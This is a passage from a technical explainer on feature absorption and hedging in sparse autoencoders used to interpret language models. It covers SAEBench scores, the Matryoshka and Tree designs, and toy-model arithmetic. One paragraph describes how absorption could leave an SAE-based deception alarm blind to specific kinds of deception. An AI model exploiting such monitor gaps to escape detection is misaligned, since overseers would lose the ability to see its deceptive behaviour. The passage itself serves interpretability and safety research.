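The ranking of the designs is less reliable, because the ReLU result reversed when the training changed. In the beta release, ReLU SAEs had less absorption than TopK and JumpReLU SAEs, and Karvonen and colleagues warned that adopting the newer designs had made absorption significantly worse. They then improved how they trained ReLU SAEs, and the new ones had the most absorption of all. After some inspection, they concluded that the earlier ReLU SAEs had scored well because many of their latents were dead, meaning they never fired. If an SAE has few working latents for specific words, few can absorb a first-letter feature.

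A low absorption score can therefore come from a poor SAE. If the main latent misses some words and no other latent covers them, those words score zero, as if nothing were wrong. The ReLU SAEs in which Zhang and colleagues found low recall without absorption failed in this way. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) wrongly states that the score would flag such a case as a serious failure. It also gives the example of a main latent that misses three words in ten while other latents cover all three, for a score of 30%. That figure is correct if the main latent is silent on those three words and no absorption is counted on the other seven. The absorption score is informative only alongside a measure of how well the main latents classify the letter, such as their F1 score.

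Zhang and colleagues also found less absorption in ReLU SAEs than in TopK SAEs, the opposite of the final SAEBench ranking. One possible reason is that their count includes only cases where the main latents don't fire, while the SAEBench fraction also includes cases where they fire weakly, which an L1 penalty encourages. If so, each ranking could be correct for its own metric.

Absorption followed substantially different patterns on Pythia-160M, a much smaller language model than Gemma. Karvonen and colleagues think this is because Pythia represents concepts such as spelling less well, so they base their main conclusions on Gemma. Their explanation is plausible because the test relies on the probe's direction matching how the model represents first letters. If the model barely represents them, the direction means little, and so does any division of it among latents.

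### Noise in the scores

No published study seems to establish how large a difference in absorption scores has to be to be meaningful, not even *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026), an audit of SAEBench. Chanin ran the evaluations five times with different random seeds on one Gemma Scope SAE, checked some of them against artificial data with known features, and tracked the scores through training. Chanin advises against using two of the evaluations, Targeted Probe Perturbation and Spurious Correlation Removal, because they did so badly. At some settings, both gave an SAE worse scores the longer it trained.

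Chanin left the absorption test out of the audit because it diagnoses one specific failure and isn't meant to measure an SAE's overall quality. The audit's noise figures therefore don't apply to it, but they give some reason for caution about small differences in absorption scores. Among four similar Matryoshka variants, each trained from three random seeds, a different one scored best for each seed on the standard test of how well a single latent can classify a concept. The absorption test starts by choosing main latents with a related method, although its task and data are different.

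The audit also weakens the wider case for Matryoshka SAEs, because both evaluations it rejected were among those where these SAEs did best in SAEBench. The absorption result doesn't depend on either evaluation. The PyPI page recommends training several SAEs with L0 values between 20 and 200, along with directly comparable baselines, to reduce the risk of mistaking noise or a difference in sparsity for progress.

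### A test on capital letters

It's also unclear whether the projection test measures the same thing for concepts other than spelling. *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?* (Jakub Dvořák, 2026) compared projection with ablation for one such concept, whether a word is capitalised, using Gemma Scope SAEs.

Dvořák first repeated the first-letter test at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B with 16k latents. The absorption rate fell from 0.127 at an L0 of 22 to 0.010 at an L0 of 445, which fits the earlier results. Absorption also appeared in a test on the last letter of a word, which gave a similar curve but higher rates than the first-letter test at medium and high L0.

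Dvořák's projection measure counted how often a single latent outside the main set dominated the contributions to the concept's direction. For capitalisation, this happened on 12% of 130 candidate words (95% confidence interval 7.7% to 19.1%). With a random direction in place of the concept's, the figure was 3% (1.4% to 8.1%). The two intervals overlap slightly, so the evidence for any absorption of capitalisation is weak. For spelling, the same measure gave 53%.

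The ablation measure detected no absorption on any of 727 candidate words in Gemma 2 2B or 273 in Gemma 2 9B. Dvořák ruled out some simple explanations. The 9B model answers the capitalisation question correctly 91% of the time, so it can do the task. At the same layer and L0, ablation detected absorption for spelling at a rate of 4.5%, so the measure still works there. When Dvořák lowered the model's spelling accuracy to about 90% by giving it fewer or corrupted examples, ablation still found absorption at rates of about 1.7% to 3.5%.

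Dvořák concludes that the projection measure over-reports absorption when a concept is spread over several latents. That goes further than the evidence because it treats ablation as the correct standard, and the ablation measure would also give zero if several latents had absorbed capitalisation together. In Dvořák's spelling task, the absorption rate by ablation rose from 1.1% to 3.0% as the model's accuracy rose from 53% to 97%, while the rate by projection stayed at about 60%. The SAE presumably hadn't changed, so the ablation rate depends partly on how well the prompt gets the model to spell.

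The published SAEBench score adds up the contributions of all the latents outside the main set, without requiring any single latent to dominate. Dvořák calls the projection measure the current SAEBench standard but uses a stricter rule that does require a dominant latent, so the 12% for capitalisation is not a SAEBench score. A concept spread over many latents would probably score higher under the published formula than under Dvořák's rule, which makes the concern about over-reporting more serious, though nobody seems to have tested this directly.

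The comparison comes from one person's blog post and uses only JumpReLU SAEs from Gemma Scope. Capitalisation was the only non-spelling property with enough words for a useful result. The others, such as common suffixes and words entirely in capitals, had between 9 and 33 words each. Dvořák has begun extending the work to another SAE design and a second property.

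## What absorption means for interpretability, and attempts to remove it

Absorption does the most harm when someone assumes a feature is absent because its latent didn't fire. Suppose a developer finds a latent that fires on deceptive answers and sets an alarm to go off whenever it fires. If the SAE also has latents for particular kinds of deception, such as inventing a source, these may have absorbed the general one, and the alarm would then miss those kinds. Researchers could find the gaps in first-letter latents because they knew each word's first letter, but deception has no comparable set of correct labels. Anyone with enough labelled examples to train a good probe for deception could use the probe as the alarm instead.

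This argument is an analogy from spelling, which is probably close to a worst case. But absorption should tend to remove common cases, because an SAE is more likely to have a specific latent for something common. In the LessWrong discussion of the 2024 work, Bloom expected frequency to strongly affect which words absorb a letter, but said the team had also seen rare words do so, such as a translation of a common word.

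Absorption also complicates circuits, which are diagrams of how parts of a model connect to produce some behaviour. If the nodes are SAE latents, a circuit for naming the first letter of E-words should need one node for "starts with E". With absorption, it also needs one for "Europe", one for "elephant" and one for every other word whose latent has absorbed "starts with E". A circuit for a single word can also mislead. For "short", it would run almost entirely through that word's own latent, which would make it look as if the model looked up the word's spelling separately, when it actually uses the general "starts with S" direction. The team made the point about extra nodes in a reply on LessWrong but didn't give a count from a real circuit.

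### Whether absorption is a defect

That reply was to a commenter who doubted that anything was wrong with the SAE. The commenter argued that an SAE with too few latents for every concept can reasonably give some specific concepts their own latents and leave the rest to a general one. On this view, the general latent means "starts with E, except elephant", and the mistake is labeling it "starts with E". The team answered that such latents make an SAE more confusing and harder to use, and gave circuits as an example.

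The commenter is right that the latent has a definite meaning. But a shortage of latents doesn't cause absorption, since the toy SAE absorbed its parent feature with one latent available per feature, and wider SAEs absorb more. Better labels would also be hard to write. Someone would first have to find the exceptions, which again takes an answer key, and then relabel the "elephant" latent too, because it now carries part of the first-letter information. Even a perfect label would describe an exception that exists only in the SAE, since the probe finds the E in "elephant" along the same direction in the model as in other words.

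Bloom therefore called absorption measurement error in the SAE method, not evidence of how the model spells. An absorbing latent can be an artefact of the SAE even though it looks like a special mechanism for one word. The team thought absorption might still help researchers understand sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. If they broke down a latent for a person with a meta-SAE and found that it contained one particular fact about that person, they might learn that the model was relying on that fact.

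People who saw absorption as a problem disagreed about what to do. One researcher who had worked on meta-SAEs suggested training an SAE against a meta-SAE, to push the SAE towards latents that the meta-SAE can't break into parts. This might move "starts with L" out of the latent for "lion", but with worse sparsity or reconstruction. A member of the team thought this was the wrong direction, because it relies even more on sparsity and on a single list of concepts, neither of which may match how the data arise. The alternative was to decompose activations at several levels, or to keep several decompositions and a quick way to tell which is useful. The first-letter test can't settle this disagreement, because it tests only one level.

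### Whether absorption explains why probes do better

*Feature Hedging* cites two results from 2025 in which SAEs did worse than simpler methods on practical tasks. Wu and colleagues found that SAEs did worse than baselines at detecting concepts and at steering a model's behaviour. Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAEs did worse than linear probes at detection, even when the probes had very few training examples. Absorption is a plausible cause because it lowers recall, but neither result separates its effect from those of other faults.

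In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) come closer by using artificial activations whose features are all known. Their data have 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and about two-thirds of the features belong to hierarchies in which a child fires only if its parent does. They trained SAEs of several designs with 4,096 latents and scored each latent as a detector of the feature it matched best. The best design, Matryoshka, reached an average F1 of about 0.88. Linear probes for the 4,096 most frequent features, trained on the same kind of data, averaged 0.974.

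Every feature in these data is a straight direction, so concepts that don't fit that assumption can't explain the gap. But absorption is only one of the remaining explanations. The features also overlap and correlate, and the SAEs have a quarter as many latents as there are features, which causes a different fault called hedging (described below). *Feature Hedging* describes absorption and hedging only as suspected core reasons for the poor results, which seems fair given the evidence. Measuring absorption's share would require datasets that differ only in whether the features form hierarchies.

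### Tied weights

Absorption requires a latent's encoder and decoder directions to differ, so tying the encoder and decoder weights prevents it. In the 2024 four-feature toy model, an SAE with tied weights recovered every feature, including the parent and child.

They then packed ten features into nine dimensions, so that each pair had a cosine similarity of about ±0.1. An ordinary SAE still absorbed the parent feature. A tied SAE still found the right features, but it no longer reconstructed its inputs perfectly, because a tied encoder can't subtract the interference between overlapping features as an untied one can. Tying also looks less effective in practice, since tied SAEs for Gemma 2 2B show signs of absorption.

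### How Matryoshka training works

Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, leave the encoder and decoder separate and change what the SAE must reconstruct. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, put the latents in a fixed order and require the early ones to work without the later ones. Their main SAE has 65,536 latents, and each training step goes as follows:

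1. The encoder computes all the latents and applies the BatchTopK rule.
2. The decoder reconstructs the activation from the first 2,048 latents alone.
3. It does so again from the first 6,144, the first 14,336, the first 30,720 and finally all 65,536.
4. Training adds up the five squared errors and adjusts the weights to reduce the total.

The loss is

Σₘ ‖*a* − *â*ₘ‖² + α · *L*_aux

where *â*ₘ is the reconstruction from the first *m* latents, the sum runs over the five sizes, and *L*_aux is a standard extra term that keeps latents from going dead.

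The toy proof's parent and child features show why a general latent must keep firing. (This arithmetic is not from the paper.) The parent occurs alone on 20% of inputs and with the child on 5%. Suppose the smallest group contains only the parent's latent. If that latent fires whenever the parent is present, the small reconstruction misses only the child, and the average squared error is 0.05. If it stops firing when the child appears, the small reconstruction misses both features on those inputs, and the error doubles to 0.10. The child's latent can't reduce this error because it isn't in the small group.

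Absorption still reduces the sparsity penalty. With an L1 penalty on both the small group and the full SAE, absorption to degree *d* adds 0.05*d*² to the error and reduces the penalty by 0.10λ*d*. The total loss is lowest at *d* = λ, so a small penalty causes only slight absorption, whereas in an ordinary SAE any penalty makes *d* = 1 optimal.

This protection works only when a cut-off falls after the parent's latent and before the child's. If both are among the first 2,048 latents, absorption still lowers the training loss as before. In shorter training runs, Bussmann and colleagues found slightly less absorption with ten groups than with five, and more with three, which fits this account.

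### What Matryoshka training achieved

Bussmann and colleagues first tried Matryoshka SAEs on artificial data with 20 features arranged in a tree. In an ordinary SAE with 20 latents, parent latents stopped firing when their children fired. In a Matryoshka SAE of the same size, the parents kept firing, and the decoder columns matched the true features with only slight mixing.

The next example uses a four-layer language model trained on simple children's stories. In an SAE with 300 latents, one latent fired on female words, including "she", "girl" and the names "Lily" and "Sue". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent did not fire on "Lily", and a latent for that name fired instead. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents and the same average sparsity had separate latents for "Lily" and "Sue" and still had a general latent that fired on both.

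The largest test used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with the same training data and settings for the Matryoshka SAEs and their rivals. At an L0 of 40, the results were:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Main latents per letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance in activations explained | 72% | 70% |

The absorption scores seem to come from the beta version of SAEBench. If so, the BatchTopK SAE's main latents failed outright on about half the words, and the difference in scores is far too large to depend on how the metric treats weak firing. The Matryoshka SAE's reconstruction was two percentage points worse, and it took about 50% longer to train. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, repeats the absorption result and calls Matryoshka the exception to the rule that wider SAEs absorb more. This slightly overstates the result, since SAEBench found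 a small rise in absorption with width for Matryoshka SAEs too.

However, Bussmann and colleagues found that on small models trained only to play chess or Othello, Matryoshka SAEs were no better than other designs at recovering the state of the board, and somewhat worse at high L0.

### Feature hedging

Matryoshka training is based on the assumption that a small group of latents will learn clean general concepts if it has to reconstruct the input without the other latents. Chanin and two co-authors dispute this in *Feature Hedging*. They show that an SAE with too few latents for its data mixes correlated features, because a latent that partly matches two features can have a lower reconstruction error than one that exactly matches one of them.

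The same parent and child illustrate this. With a single latent that fires whenever the parent is present and writes f₁ + *h*·f₂, the average squared error is

0.05(1 − *h*)² + 0.20*h*²

A pure parent latent has *h* = 0 and an error of 0.05. The error is lowest, at 0.04, when *h* = 0.2, so training favours a latent whose output always includes a little of the child. When Chanin and co-authors trained a one-latent SAE on features with these rates, the child's share was about a quarter of the parent's in both the encoder and the decoder. Training could also adjust the encoder, which the calculation above holds fixed. A stronger sparsity penalty didn't help, because the mixed latent fires no more often than a pure one.

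Hedging can also mix features that tend to occur together but have no hierarchy, though a strong enough sparsity penalty may prevent this. If two features tend not to occur together, the latent for one includes a negative component of the other. When the SAE had two latents for two correlated features with no hierarchy, it separated them correctly. For a parent and child feature, however, adding a second latent replaces hedging with absorption, so changing an SAE's width exchanges one fault for the other.

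*Feature Hedging* tests for hedging in language models by adding 64 new latents to a trained SAE and continuing training. If an old latent had mixed in a feature that now has its own latent, the old latent's decoder column should shift along the new latent's direction. Absorption changes the parent's encoder row but not its decoder column, so it shouldn't produce this shift. In SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, the shift exceeded the level expected by chance at every width from 128 to 65,536 latents, and it was much larger at 4,096 and below. In one case, a new latent tracked style sheets in web pages, and the old latent that changed most tracked "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly to link to them.

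The smallest group in the Gemma Matryoshka SAE has 2,048 latents, which is in the range where hedging was worst. Those measurements came from ordinary SAEs, so they don't show how much a Matryoshka SAE hedges, but its inner groups are under the same pressure to hedge. Bussmann and colleagues tested a variant whose results are consistent with this argument. They stopped the larger reconstructions from influencing the smaller groups, which should let those groups hedge. Absorption improved at low L0, but the latents became worse at classifying concepts.

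### Balancing the two faults

Absorption subtracts the child from the parent's encoder row and hedging adds it, so the two can cancel. *Feature Hedging* proposes balancing them by multiplying each group's loss by a weight. A weight of zero on the inner groups gives an ordinary SAE, and equal weights give a standard Matryoshka SAE. In a toy model with one parent and three equally common children, an inner weight of 0.25 gave an almost perfect result. When the children occurred on 2%, 20% and 50% of the parent's appearances, no single weight worked for all of them. At the best compromise, the parent's latent still hedged slightly towards the most common child and partly excluded the rarest.

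Chanin and co-authors then trained SAEs with 32,768 latents in five groups on Gemma 2 2B, using ten random seeds for each setting. They got good results by giving each group 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one, which leaves the smallest group with about a third of the full weight. These SAEs beat both the ordinary and the standard Matryoshka SAEs at classifying concepts with a single latent, and they split letters less. Their absorption scores remained good. They also scored better on Targeted Probe Perturbation, but this is weak evidence because Chanin has since audited that metric and advised against using it.

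### Designs from 2026

*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) builds the hierarchy into the SAE. Each latent below the top level has an assigned parent and can fire only if that parent fires. A child can't fire in place of its parent, so it can't absorb the parent's feature, but it could still absorb a general feature whose latent isn't its parent. During training, the method periodically moves dead latents to parents that fire often or reconstruct poorly. As in a Matryoshka SAE, each level must reconstruct the input together with the levels above it.

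Cao and colleagues tested SAEs with about 24,600 latents on GPT-2 small, at L0 values from 32 to 80. Tree and Matryoshka SAEs had similar absorption, well below that of TopK SAEs, and Tree SAEs reconstructed activations better than both. With about 6,100 latents, the Tree SAE also had less absorption than the Matryoshka SAE. The scores appear only on charts. They aren't directly comparable with the 0.05 and 0.49 for Gemma, because Cao and colleagues followed the 2024 first-letter procedure, with other settings similar to SAEBench's, and counted a latent as representing a letter only if its F1 exceeded 0.4.

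Their paper also shows why keeping a parent latent active isn't enough. One latent in a Tree SAE fired on words about time, such as "today" and "morning", but also fired weakly whenever an unrelated latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" did. A general latent can avoid holes by firing where it shouldn't, which lowers its precision. An absorption score wouldn't detect this, because it counts only what the main latent misses.

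Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, mainly aimed to make latents consistent from one training run to the next. They trained a Matryoshka SAE, kept the early latents that mattered most to the model's next-word predictions, held fixed what those latents read, and retrained everything else. Seven rounds of this produced a core of 197 latents to build into new SAEs. On Gemma 2 2B, with 65k latents, these SAEs had less absorption on SAEBench than standard Matryoshka SAEs, again shown only on charts. In the main version, the core was exempt from the sparsity limit, but a version that counted it gave similar overall trends. At the lowest L0 values, automatic explanations of the main version's latents became much less accurate.
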